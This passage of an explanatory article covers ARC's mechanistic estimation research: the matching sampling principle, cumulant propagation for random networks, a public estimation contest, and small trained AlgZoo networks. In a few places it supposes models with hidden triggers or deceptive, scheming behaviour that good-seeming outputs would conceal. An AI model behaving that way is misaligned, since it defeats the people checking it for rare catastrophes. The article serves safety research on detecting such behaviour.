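Sampling does well because it is right on average whatever the structure, but it doesn't use that structure. Neyman therefore thinks a mechanistic estimator can do worse than sampling only if its explanation is incomplete. He compares this to an argument by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky that anyone who knows why a non-random algorithm does worse than a randomised one should be able to use that knowledge to design a better non-random one.

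### Is matching sampling enough?

In the ten-bit example, the mechanistic estimator always beats sampling, but only narrowly at a budget of about 500 runs. Neyman expects many computations to have a similar range of budgets, where most of the error comes from unstructured details that can only be learned by running the computation. The general principle is therefore only that mechanistic estimation should match sampling.

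To be useful for rare catastrophes, however, ARC's estimators have to do much better than sampling, not just match it. If a catastrophe has probability 10⁻¹² and there is time for a million runs, the accuracy condition allows a typical error of 10⁻⁹, which is a thousand times the probability, so an estimator that returned 0 would satisfy the condition.

Neyman expects mechanistic estimators to outperform sampling on trained networks. Sampling is no more accurate for a highly structured network than for an unstructured one with the same variance, whereas a mechanistic estimator can use any structure that π describes, and trained networks have a lot of it. If such an estimator matches sampling even in the least favourable cases, it should do much better on trained networks, unless ε is tiny. This expectation is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the principle, which gives the same guarantee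 for every θ.

Methods such as importance sampling can be far more accurate than plain sampling, but the principle may cover them too. Suppose a new architecture M′ runs M on m random inputs and returns the average. Its output has 1/m of the variance of M's output, so matching one run of M′ amounts to matching m runs of M. Neyman uses this construction to remove ε from the principle. M′ could instead be a cleverer sampling method that is right on average, and an estimator that matched one run of M′ would then match that method. The argument isn't quite complete, because it requires a single estimator to work for all the architectures constructed this way.

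In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) conjecture that a mechanistic procedure can match any other estimation procedure if it has a record of how any parameters were trained or selected. They acknowledge that this is bold, since it would cover predictions such as how often one chess network beats another. Christiano goes further in *Returning to ARC*, saying that ARC believes mechanistic estimates improve faster with computing time than those from the best empirical method, for all problems.

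### Building the explanation during training

The principle as stated guarantees only that π exists. Neyman also gives a "train and explain" version, in which an algorithm has to find π. A training algorithm T turns a random seed s into parameters θ. The seed determines the network's initial weights and the order of its training data. An explaining algorithm E receives the same seed, so it can follow the training run and build π as T builds θ. The conjecture is that every T has an E that takes at most a constant times as long as T. The accuracy condition then averages over seeds as well as contexts.

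If E takes as long as T, making a network with an explanation takes twice as long as making the network alone. Neyman calls this an "alignment tax" of 100% and considers it small compared with the benefit of avoiding catastrophe. But the conjecture allows any constant factor, so the real tax could be much higher. A later section discusses whether anyone can find such explanations for trained networks.

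The original principle is a special case in which T and E have unlimited computing time, so T can choose the worst possible θ and E the most helpful π. ARC expects an intermediate version to hold for any limit on T's time or memory, as long as E has the same limit.

In the train-and-explain version, G doesn't have to check that π is true, because π comes from E, and a proof that E and G work as a pair would already guarantee accurate estimates on average over training runs. In ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture, by contrast, the verifier has to reject nearly all random circuits whatever advice it receives.

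Requiring G to check its advice would also rule out some useful advice. Suppose T tries millions of random settings of θ and keeps the one with the highest average output. The chosen function has no structure that explains its high average, which is just the result of a long search. E can record that the search took place but can't prove it to G in a few bits. Neyman is willing to let G use this advice without checking it.

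He estimates that a version with checkable advice would have to multiply G's time by roughly the length of θ. If θ has k bits and each value of θ gives a completely different random function, the most extreme of the 2ᵏ functions has a squared deviation from one half about k times as large as usual. G would then need about k times as many runs to match sampling. For the half-million-weight networks in ARC's contest, the factor would be at least half a million, and Neyman doubts that this would be feasible in practice.

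### One estimator for every program

In the most general case of the principle, M is a universal Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. M runs the program θ on c and x for up to a million steps. The principle then implies that a single estimator can handle every such program, if it has an explanation of the program's structure. Solving this case would solve the others too, because any architecture and its parameters can be rewritten as a program only slightly longer than the parameters.

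The program can also go into c instead of θ. There is then no advice, and G only has to be accurate on average over random programs. But it has to become more accurate as ε shrinks, and every program has some chance of being chosen. A particular 1,000-bit program, for example, has a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so G could ignore its structure only until ε became extremely small. Neyman thinks such an estimator would probably have to search systematically for structure.

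He suggests that compression might lead to a proof. He calls a program efficiently compressible if a much shorter one can reconstruct it in time proportional to its length. For example, the circuit Hilton used to illustrate surprise accounting consists of a random half and a negated copy, so a shorter program could store one half and derive the other. The proof would have two steps:

1. Find an estimator that needs no advice and works for every program that isn't efficiently compressible.
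2. For a compressible program, let π be the compressed version, and use the same estimator on π.

The first step relies on the hope that any structure that could mislead the estimator would also make the program compressible. A program that can't be compressed would then have no such structure, so methods that work for random programs should work for it too. Neyman thinks this would make random recurrent networks an important test, because they reuse the same weights at every step and can in principle carry out any computation. He wasn't sure whether an algorithm could learn the compressed version during training.

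By 2026, ARC still thought that some form of compression was the best way to communicate structure, but Winer described its ideas as half-baked. One problem is choosing which kind of compression to use. AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that learned board games by playing against itself, can be described very briefly by the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed. But reconstructing the network from this description means repeating the training run, which takes far longer than Neyman's definition allows. Winer suggests that the advice might have to be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

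The length of the shortest description doesn't measure structure either. A string of random bits can't be compressed, but the only important thing about it is that it is random. Winer therefore uses sophistication, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set of which the string is a typical member. A random string has almost no sophistication, because it is a typical member of the set of all strings of its length. If π described a distribution from which a network's trained weights could be a typical random draw, ARC might be able to extend its methods for random networks to trained ones.

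Neither quantity is computable unless the programs have a time limit. A more serious problem is that, according to Winer, ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. He thinks good toy examples would be a huge step forward, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

### Could the principle be wrong?

ARC's conjecture is hard to refute because it depends on the word "mechanistic", which ARC has not fully defined. In his talk *Low Probability Estimation*, Jacob Hilton said that ARC's researchers can confidently classify most algorithms as mechanistic or not, with few borderline cases remaining, but that they can't yet state the definition so that anyone else could apply it. A critic who found an average that no mechanistic method could estimate as well as sampling would have to rely on ARC's judgement about which methods count as mechanistic.

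The missing definition matters less for particular algorithms, because anyone can measure an estimator's error and computing time and compare them with sampling's. The definition is still needed to exclude clever sampling methods, which can also beat plain sampling but would miss a hidden trigger that none of their samples activate.

Explanations raise a similar problem. Whenever a mechanistic estimator does worse than sampling, ARC can reply that π was incomplete, as Neyman does for the circuit. This reply can't excuse every failure, because π's length is limited and a single θ with no adequate short explanation would refute the principle. But proving that no such explanation exists would probably be very difficult. The train-and-explain version is easier to test in practice, because ARC has to produce an algorithm that finds π within a fixed budget.

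### Inputs from the real world

The principle assumes that x consists of random bits, but ARC ultimately cares about inputs such as the messages people send to a chatbot. ARC would learn about these inputs from samples, as in Winer's pipeline, and apply the ban on sampling only to the model.

In Winer's example of inputs that follow a bell curve with an unknown mean, the gain over plain sampling can be large. Suppose the variance is 1, the true mean is 0, and the network returns 1 whenever the input is above 3, which happens with probability of about 0.00135. Running the network on 1,000 sampled inputs and counting the 1s gives a typical error of about 0.0012, almost as large as the probability itself. Using the same samples to estimate the mean, and then calculating the probability from the bell curve, reduces the typical error to about 0.00014.

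For realistic data, ARC would need much more flexible assumptions than a bell curve. Winer suggests, for instance, that the inputs might come from a generative network whose parameters are unknown. He reports that ARC has spent very little time on the problem, but that within a few months it went from not knowing how to approach the problem to having a series of well-defined technical questions. Wu and colleagues still list the problem as a key challenge.

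The line between learning about the inputs and testing the model is also unclear. In his reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Christiano considers a distribution that draws inputs at random but rejects any on which the model misbehaves. If an estimator learned this description from samples, it would conclude, without analysing the model, that the model always behaves well. Christiano answers by appealing to ARC's preference for simple facts. He argues that no learning system would adopt such a complicated description when much simpler ones would fit the data.

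ARC hasn't yet turned that preference into an algorithm. Christiano is willing to leave this until later because he thinks that if ARC fails, it will probably also fail in settings where the inputs are fully specified, such as a network interacting with a Python interpreter.

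## What has been shown for random networks and other random problems?

ARC has tested the matching sampling principle mostly on problems with random parameters. Its main result so far is about wide MLPs with random weights. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues showed how to estimate such a network's average output from its weights alone, often more accurately than sampling does with the same amount of compute.

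Wu and colleagues draw every input number from a standard normal distribution and every weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, where n is the network's width. They predict the average output of one particular network over these random inputs, whereas most theory about wide random networks averages over all possible weights. They average over networks only to score the method.

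### Cumulants and a single neuron

The method, cumulant propagation, describes the activations at each layer by statistics called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. A third-order cumulant is the part of a three-way average that means and covariances can't account for:

E[XYZ] = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X)κ(Y,Z) + κ(Y)κ(X,Z) + κ(Z)κ(X,Y) + κ(X,Y,Z),

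where κ stands for the cumulant of the variables in brackets. Higher orders follow the same pattern. If the variables are jointly Gaussian, every cumulant above second order is zero. A cumulant is also zero if its variables split into two groups that are independent of each other, so setting an unknown cumulant to zero extends the presumption of independence to larger groups of variables.

Take a single neuron whose input z follows the standard bell curve. ReLU(z) equals 0 half the time and z the other half. Its first three cumulants are:

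- Mean: 1/√(2π), about 0.399.
- Variance: the average square is 1/2, so the variance is 1/2 − 1/(2π), about 0.341.
- Third cumulant: about 0.326. It isn't zero because the output has a long tail on the right and none on the left.

The output of one neuron is therefore far from Gaussian. But each neuron in the next layer adds up n such outputs with random weights, and a sum of many weakly related numbers is close to Gaussian. These sums get closer to Gaussian as the network gets wider, so a few low-order cumulants can describe them well.

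### The algorithm, layer by layer

The user chooses the highest order K to track. For K = 2, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no covariance.
2. Apply the weights. If the current values have means μ and covariance matrix Σ, their weighted sums have means Wμ and covariance matrix WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. Treat each weighted sum as Gaussian, and calculate the mean and variance of its ReLU as for the single neuron above.
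4. For each pair of different neurons, multiply their covariance by the probability that the first is active and by the probability that the second is active.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every hidden layer, apply the final weights, and return the means.

With one hidden layer, the answer is exact because the first weighted sums are Gaussian. In the toy network ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), for example, each sum has variance 2, so each ReLU has a mean of √2 × 0.399 = 0.564, and the total is 1.128. The approximation begins with the second hidden layer.

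Step 4 comes from a Hermite expansion, which writes a function as a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated with each other under a bell curve. For the standard bell curve, the expansion of ReLU begins

ReLU(z) = 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) + ...

If two neurons have standard Gaussian inputs with covariance ρ, each polynomial contributes its own term to the covariance of their outputs:

0.25ρ + 0.080ρ² + 0.007ρ⁴ + ...

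Step 4 keeps only the first term. Two different neurons in a random network typically have a covariance of around 1/√n, which is 1/16 at width 256. The ρ² term is then about 2% of the first, and even less in wider networks.

### Why repeated neurons need a correction

A neuron's variance is its covariance with itself, so ρ is 1 and the later terms don't become small. The first term alone gives a variance of 0.25, while the true value is 0.341. This 27% error is the same at every width, and it makes the estimated variances in the next layer too low. The same problem affects any higher-order cumulant in which one neuron appears more than once.

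Wu and colleagues solved it with "power cumulants". They expand the square, cube and higher powers of ReLU separately, so that the algorithm can treat repeated neurons differently from distinct ones. For K = 2, this means calculating each variance exactly, as step 3 does. When K is odd, a second correction tracks one extra number from the next order up, which for K = 1 is the average variance of the neurons.

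They also tested the algorithm without the corrections. Its squared error then stopped falling as the networks got wider, and it could no longer compete with sampling. With the corrections, the squared error fell in proportion to 1/nᴷ, as their theory predicted. ARC had introduced cumulant propagation in 2022, and Hilton writes that its researchers found these details only because they were trying to outperform sampling.

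### What the theorems guarantee

A network of width n has n³ third-order cumulants, or about 17 million at width 256. A "factorised" version of the algorithm stores them more compactly. Each ReLU layer creates some new third-order cumulants, which later layers transform, so the algorithm can store each layer's contribution as a few n-by-n tables. The estimates stay the same, and for wide networks the computing time falls by a factor of about n.

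Wu and colleagues proved two theorems about networks with a fixed number of hidden layers and a growing width n. Both give the mean squared error on average over random weights, and both ignore constant factors:

- The basic version reaches a squared error of ε² in time n²/ε². Sampling takes the same time, because it needs 1/ε² runs and each run takes n² steps.
- If ε² is no larger than about 1/n², the factorised version takes time n/ε², which is n times faster than sampling.

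The theorems assume that ε shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n, and that the activation functions are polynomials. ReLU is not a polynomial, so the theorems don't cover the networks in the experiments, though the researchers believe that more work would extend the proofs to general activation functions. Because the constants are unknown, experiments are also needed to find how wide a network must be before the method has an advantage.

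Depth is the method's main weakness. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its squared error, as a fraction of the output's variance, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. Doubling the depth would multiply this limit by 4 for K = 2 and by 16 for K = 4, whereas sampling error doesn't grow with depth. Their measurements roughly followed the conjectured curve. They believe a mechanistic method without this weakness exists, but nobody has found one for networks whose depth grows with their width. The case where width is fixed and ε shrinks towards zero is also open.

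### Measurements at width 256

The experiments used ReLU networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers. To find the true averages, the researchers ran about 17 billion random inputs through each network. They compared the factorised algorithms with sampling that used the same number of arithmetic operations. At width 256, the algorithms' squared error was about 1,000 times lower than sampling's with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower with four. With eight hidden layers, the algorithms became worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. They did badly in narrow networks, where tracking more orders of cumulants could increase the error. Results were similar with two other common activation functions.

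They also tried a tougher comparison, quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random sampling does. It improved on plain sampling by a factor of 1 to 10, much less than cumulant propagation did in the shallower networks.

So far the algorithms' advantage is only in the number of arithmetic operations, and in practice they often take longer to run than sampling does. Most of the time goes on small operations that hardly affect the operation count, and ARC made no serious attempt to speed them up. The running time could probably be reduced.

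The results for rare events matter more for ARC's purposes. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether the neuron's input exceeded 3, so that the network's average output became a small probability. The third-order algorithm used about as much computing as 5,695 samples. Sampling that many times is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% even for probabilities around 1 in 570,000, and it beat every other method they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,700.

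This is the clearest sign so far that a mechanistic method can estimate the probability of events too rare for sampling to find. But these events are easy cases because they lie in the tail of a nearly Gaussian distribution. A model with a hidden trigger could have a rare output that barely affects its low-order cumulants.

The estimates change smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can use them to train a network. Wu and colleagues trained a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher of width 16 by lowering the estimated difference between their outputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. The researchers suggest that the estimates get worse as the student's weights become less random.

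### Halfspaces, formulas and permanents

Cumulant propagation is what the Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls a deduction–projection estimator. It alternates between deduction steps, which carry out the next part of the computation exactly, and projection steps, which simplify the result before it becomes too complicated to store. ARC has used the same design to estimate averages of products in which each factor depends on its own random parameters and on a shared random input x.

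Random halfspaces are the easiest case to picture. Each of k random directions in n-dimensional space defines a halfspace, which contains all the points on its side of a plane through the origin. The problem is to find the probability that a random point x lies in all k halfspaces. This is also the probability that k neurons in the first layer of a random ReLU network are all active at once.

Treating the halfspaces as independent gives 1/2ᵏ, but two halfspaces overlap more when their directions are closer. Suppose there are two directions, 60 degrees apart:

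1. After the first halfspace, the estimator could record only that half of the points remain. The second halfspace would then halve this again, for an estimate of 1/4.
2. It could also record which way the remaining points lean, which is towards the first direction. This adds cos(60°)/(2π), or about 0.080, and the estimate becomes 0.330.
3. The exact answer is 1/3. The small remaining error comes from finer details of the region's shape.

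With many halfspaces, the exact region becomes too complicated to describe, so the estimator keeps only some of its details. It keeps those most likely to affect the answer once the remaining halfspaces are included, rather than those that best describe the region itself. Because the distribution of the remaining halfspaces' directions is known, the estimator can calculate in advance how much each kind of detail will matter on average. ARC calls this "mechanistic L² sketching". The method uses ordinary linear algebra to find the eigenfunctions of a matrix-like object that describes the remaining factors, and keeps those with the largest eigenvalues.

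ARC applied the same approach to counting the solutions of random 3-SAT formulas. Such a formula is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three conditions, such as "x₁ is true or x₄ is false or x₇ is true". A random assignment satisfies one clause with probability 7/8. Two clauses with no variables in common both hold with probability 49/64, about 0.766. If one clause contains "x₁ is true", the other contains "x₁ is false", and they share no other variables, they can't both fail, and the probability that both hold drops to 0.75. If both contain "x₁ is true" instead, it rises to about 0.781. The estimator has to account for how these small differences accumulate over many clauses.

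ARC's estimators for halfspaces and 3-SAT match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors. ARC also has a second method for 3-SAT, which simulates random walks and works for a wider class of products. In that class, an adversary may choose the sizes of certain coefficients as long as their signs are random.

ARC is further behind on the permanents of random matrices of 0s and 1s. A permanent is a sum of products, and these products are correlated because they share entries. If the entries are instead +1 or −1 at random, the products are uncorrelated and it is trivial to match sampling. In all these problems, ARC relied on a high degree of symmetry to calculate which details to keep, and it isn't obvious how to do this without that symmetry.

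ARC had hoped to prove that some mechanistic estimator always strictly beats sampling, rather than only matching it, with a finite "cumulative squared error". *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports on this conjecture. For sampling this quantity is infinite, presumably because the squared error after N runs is proportional to 1/N, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit. A finite total therefore requires the error to fall slightly faster than 1/N, which amounts to a logarithmic speedup.

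ARC found estimators with this speedup for random formulas like those above, with clauses of any fixed length, and for certain products of random tensors. It also found one for the covariance of the output of several linear operations applied in sequence, which works even for the worst possible choice of operations. But the general conjecture is false. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample and the disproof during a collaboration between OpenAI and ARC, and ARC announced this on 4 December 2026. The result does not refute the matching sampling principle, which requires estimators only to match sampling, not to beat it.

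### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC ran a public contest in which outsiders could try to fix the problem with depth. Entrants submitted programs that take the weights of a random ReLU network and estimate each neuron's average activation. AIcrowd scored each program by multiplying the mean squared error of its last-layer estimates by the share of the computing budget it used. Lower scores were better, and in the main rounds shares below 10% counted as 10%. The rules allowed any method, including sampling, but ARC wrote that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

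| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 256 | 1,024 |
| Hidden layers | 32 | 16 |
| Budget per network (operations) | 272 billion | 2.2 trillion |
| Approximate number of samples this buys | 65,000 | 65,000 |
| Prizes | $50,000 | $100,000 |

Of the Phase 2 money, $80,000 was for the three best scores and $20,000 for the algorithmic idea that most advanced ARC's research.

The best Phase 1 methods, at least on the public leaderboard, tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. An entrant, jamesrahenry (2026), summarised dozens of the write-ups with help from a language model in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*. The summary predates the final evaluation on unseen networks, and most of its figures come from the entrants themselves.

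Many of the strongest entries replaced random inputs with a fixed set of about 66,000 points, spread as evenly as possible in all directions. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling this way. Another entrant proved that, for an idealised network of infinite width, a fixed set of this size allows hardly any improvement unless some points have negative weights.

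Others tried to make cumulant propagation work. James Henry, who wrote the census, tuned a version of it in *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32*, but his own sampling entry scored almost six times better. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* describes two entries. The first was a mechanistic method that redesigned the projection step and fitted some of its coefficients to data. The second, built to score well, was a hybrid that ran evenly spread points through the network and corrected the result with an analytic estimate at the ninth layer. The correction reduced the hybrid's error by about 18%.

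| Phase 1 entry | Method | Public score (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|
| *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32* | Cumulant propagation | 17.7 |
| Team Puffi, first entry | Cumulant propagation, new projection step | 16.5 |
| AIcrowd's reference | Plain sampling | 6.5 |
| Henry's other entry | Improved sampling | 3.1 |
| skye_nygaard | Evenly spread points | 1.6 |
| Team Puffi, second entry | Evenly spread points with analytic correction | 0.9 |
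| Public leader in August | Unpublished | 0.2 |

Two entries with even lower scores disappeared from the leaderboard when AIcrowd rescored it, and no published technique could explain their accuracy. The new leader's method was also unknown in August, though its use of computation resembled that of the method using evenly spread points.

### Why cumulant propagation lost at depth 32

Errors in one layer feed into the next. In one entrant's measurements, 95% of the error at each step came from the layer before. Improving a single part of the calculation often made the results worse, because the existing errors partly cancelled. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, for instance, reports that replacing the rough formula for covariances in step 4 with an exact one gave the worst results of all the versions tried. Plain sampling beat the original version by a factor of 4.4.

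The scoring rule also favoured sampling. Henry found that a simple analytic method and plain sampling were about equally accurate at width 256 and depth 32 when given the same amount of computing. But the analytic method needs only about as much computing as 512 samples, and the score gave no credit for using less than 10% of the budget, which is enough for about 6,500 samples. A sampling entry could therefore use all 6,500 without penalty. A mechanistic entry would have had to track higher orders to benefit from the spare budget, and one entrant calculated that tracking the third-order cumulants in full would take 1.4 to 3.4 times the whole budget.

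A bigger compute budget would not have made ARC's published algorithm competitive. jamesrahenry reports that Team Puffi's new projection step had 77% less error than ARC's third-order version, and 48% less than the fourth-order version while using about 1/200 as much compute. It still had 7.9 times the error of evenly spread points, which implies about 15 times for ARC's fourth-order version. Choosing better what to keep at each layer therefore seems to matter most, since keeping more takes a lot of compute and helps little.

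These results do not refute ARC's expectation, because it concerned the best possible algorithm, not the best one people could find in two months. But the matching sampling principle remains unconfirmed even for random networks once the depth is an eighth of the width.

### Phase 2

AIcrowd made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower so that methods like cumulant propagation could compete. The ratio of depth to width fell from 1/8 to 1/64, the same as in ARC's four-layer networks of width 256. If the error depends mainly on this ratio, as Wu and colleagues conjecture, cumulant propagation should again have become much better than sampling.

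The fullest public account is *Everything we tried*, by the one-person team 504aldo. In September the team was in about tenth place with a version of ARC's third-order algorithm that scored about 200 times better than sampling. ARC's version would have used 3.7 times the budget, so most of the work went into making it more efficient. The final program used a quarter of the budget.

504aldo also found that a substitute requiring little compute could replace most of the fourth-order calculation. The part that mattered was nearly proportional to the covariances, with one constant for each layer, and adding this approximation halved the error without requiring more compute. Nobody has explained why this works. Attempts to leave out the older layers' contributions failed badly. Keeping only the third-order cumulants that the four most recent layers had created raised the error to around 50 times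 that of the final program, so departures from the bell curve in the early layers still affect the last one.

*Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes a simpler hybrid, a weighted average of covariance propagation (75%) and sampling (25%). The hybrid improved on its baseline by 25%, but its score was more than 50 times worse than 504aldo's.

504aldo chose the directions and ran the experiments, and Claude wrote all the code. Many other entrants worked similarly. ARC had encouraged this, partly to learn whether language models could make progress on its problems when given a clear score to improve.

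The leading entries in September used less compute and were more accurate than 504aldo's, but their authors had not published their methods. 504aldo guessed that these entries didn't use the same kind of expansion. Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026, and according to one entrant the winners were due to be announced on 15 November. As of early December, neither ARC nor AIcrowd appears to have announced final results for either phase, so it isn't known whether the Phase 2 winners used mechanistic, sampling or hybrid methods.

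## Can explanations of trained networks be found?

Cumulant propagation works for wide random networks because their high-order cumulants are small. According to Hilton, gradient descent can make particular high-order cumulants much more important, so the method may leave out the ones that matter most in a trained network.

Suppose two numbers inside a network, X and Y, are each +1 or −1 at random, and training has made a third number, Z, equal to XY. All three means and all the covariances are 0, because any one of the numbers gives no information about either of the others. An estimator that tracks only means and covariances would treat the three as independent and estimate the average of XYZ as 0. But XYZ is always 1, so if a harmful output depended on this product, the estimate for that output could be completely wrong.

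Tracking all the high-order cumulants would take far too long, because a layer of 256 neurons has about 280 trillion of the sixth order alone. But naming six neurons takes only 48 bits, so the advice string π has room to list the few cumulants that matter. Finding out which ones matter is the hard part. Hilton hopes that an algorithm could update the advice a little after every gradient step.

In ARC's compression idea, π describes a distribution that could typically produce the trained weights. Hilton doubts that this works as stated. A network could start by running its own weights through a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The estimator might then need a compressed description of the function's output, which compressing the weights wouldn't provide.

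### Training only the second layer

Writing for the Alignment Research Center in 2025, Neyman described its first serious attempt at trained networks. It concerns networks with one very wide hidden layer and a single output. The first layer's weights stay random, and only the second layer is trained. The estimator has to match sampling for every possible second layer, on average over random first layers.

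Cumulant propagation doesn't work here, because the second layer can combine the hidden neurons in a way that makes high-order cumulants the largest. ARC instead approximates the network, up to its final activation function, by a polynomial in the inputs. It writes this as a sum of Hermite polynomials, the same kind that it used for ReLU in random networks. With a single input x that follows the standard bell curve, the polynomial might be

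f(x) = bx + c(x² − 1).

Its mean is 0, its variance is b² + 2c², and its third cumulant is 6b²c + 8c³. Each term is a product of copies of the coefficients b and c. With more inputs, the coefficients of degree d fill a d-dimensional table, or tensor, which ARC named after the Hebrew letter shin. The cumulants are sums over all the ways of connecting copies of these tensors, and they determine the network's average output.

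The tensors serve as the advice. They fit into π as long as the hidden layer has more neurons than the number of samples the estimator has to match, and ARC believes that an algorithm could learn them alongside gradient descent. The remaining problem is to add up infinitely many terms. If the hidden layer is vastly wider than the input, there is time to approximate the sum by brute force. Otherwise the estimator needs a quick way to identify negligible terms, a problem ARC had only partly solved in 2025. Winer admitted in June 2026 that ARC didn't fully understand any non-trivial problem involving structure, which suggests that this one was still unsolved.

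A complete solution would still cover only a narrow case, because developers train every layer of a real network and rarely make one layer so much wider than the input. Neyman also thought the algorithm might be too complicated to beat sampling in practice.

### The 432-weight network

ARC has also studied very small networks in which every layer is trained. Its AlgZoo collection contains networks with 8 to 1,408 weights that perform simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that read a sequence one number at a time and find the position of the second-largest number.

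| Weights | Hidden neurons | Length of sequence | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | Full |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

ARC explained the smallest of the three networks in about 40 bits by going through its regions one by one. The 32-weight network has too many regions for this approach to count as a good explanation, so ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. Estimating the network's accuracy this way was roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC also learned enough to hand-build a version that is right 99.99% of the time.

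For the 432-weight network, ARC looked for small groups of neurons that receive almost nothing from the rest. Neurons 2 and 4 form one such group. If x is the latest number, and the weights are rescaled and rounded, the two neurons update as follows:

new n₂ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄)

new n₄ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

Both start at 0. On the sequence 0.5, 1.2, 0.8, 2.0, they take these values:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
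|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

The sum is always the largest number so far (or 0, if every number has been negative). Neuron 2 stores the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 stores how far the latest one exceeds it.

Neurons 6 and 7 use these values to calculate how far the latest number falls short of the largest so far, but neuron 6 leaves out the number just before the latest. After the network has read 0.8, neuron 7 is at 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, while neuron 6 leaves out the 1.2 and stays at 0. The difference between their values shows that the number left out was the largest. This helps with the task because the maximum changes only when the largest number is left out, and it then becomes the second-largest number. Neuron 1 instead leaves out the number two places before the latest.

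ARC extended this idea into a hand-built network with 22 hidden neurons that is right 99% of the time. But ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to hand-built ones. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and errors from rounding the weights matter more in the more complex neurons.

A full explanation has to account for how often the network fails as well as why it usually succeeds. Someone who assumed that the trained network worked like the hand-built one and predicted an accuracy of 99% would be off by 3.7 percentage points. Running the network on about 33 random sequences typically gives an estimate that good. ARC therefore asks for a method that is as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computing. Because a single estimate could be right by luck, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many noisy versions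 of the network. ARC would consider success on this network a major research breakthrough.

Outsiders have made some progress. One reader found that a simple formula predicts the activations of four neurons well from the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another, Martin Keane, found that the network is right every time if all but the two largest numbers are set to zero. Its hidden state then follows a spiral, and the output weights convert the angle into a position. Once he knew which neurons were active at each step, he could reduce the rest of the computation to a single matrix for each pair of positions. When asked to turn this into an estimate of the network's accuracy, he posted a further analysis of the matrices but wasn't sure it was what ARC wanted. Since the network makes no mistakes on the two largest numbers alone, its 4.7% error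 rate must come from the other eight, which his analysis leaves out.

In 2026 another reader announced a tool that calculates the accuracy exactly from the weights, and reported that the network fails only when two numbers of neighbouring rank are too close in value. The code is private. The tool's figure agrees with sampling to six decimal places, but sampling noise should cause a larger difference unless the sample had around a hundred billion sequences. The tool may therefore be classifying errors that sampling has already found, which would not meet ARC's standard. Christiano had written in the same discussion that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone for ARC, and that he didn't think any existing interpretability method could do it either.

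### How would a search know what to explain?

David Matolcsi contributed to the AlgZoo work, but his main doubts are about larger models. He put the chance that ARC's ambitious plan would work at about 0%, and said his colleagues usually put it at 10–20%. He compared the project to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool while another plans the road in New York.

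When Matolcsi worked at ARC, its plan was to score explanations and have an algorithm search for a good one within a budget set as a percentage of the computing used for training. His main objection is about what he calls capacity allocation, meaning how the search would divide this budget. In his example of apples and the Moon, a search that tried to rediscover gravity could run out of computing before it reached anything relevant to deception. Restricting the search to what the model understands might help, but he suspects that this treats the model too much like a person. He sees no sense in asking what a network that finds the second-largest number "understands".

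In a reply, a supporter of the plan argued that gradient descent already solves a similar problem. As training lowers a language model's loss, the model learns a sensible mixture of memorised facts, such as that "Obama" follows "Barack", and general rules, such as how fruit falls, without being told which to memorise. An explanation trained in parallel would only need to accept a fact as basic where the model had done so. A deceptive model behaves well because of its plans, so the explanation should not accept its good behaviour as a basic fact.

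Matolcsi was not convinced. He isn't surprised that preferring simple models produces useful ones, but he says this preference doesn't necessarily prevent scheming. His objection that a score can't single out scheming from other details irrelevant to performance therefore still stands. His argument seems stronger, since a score based on the loss rewards an explanation only for details that affect the loss.

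ARC also considered using a catastrophe detector to direct the search. The search would treat the model and the detector as a single network and look for an explanation of why that network rarely reports a catastrophe. It would start at the detector and work backwards to the relevant parts of the model. Matolcsi knew of no actual plan for doing this.

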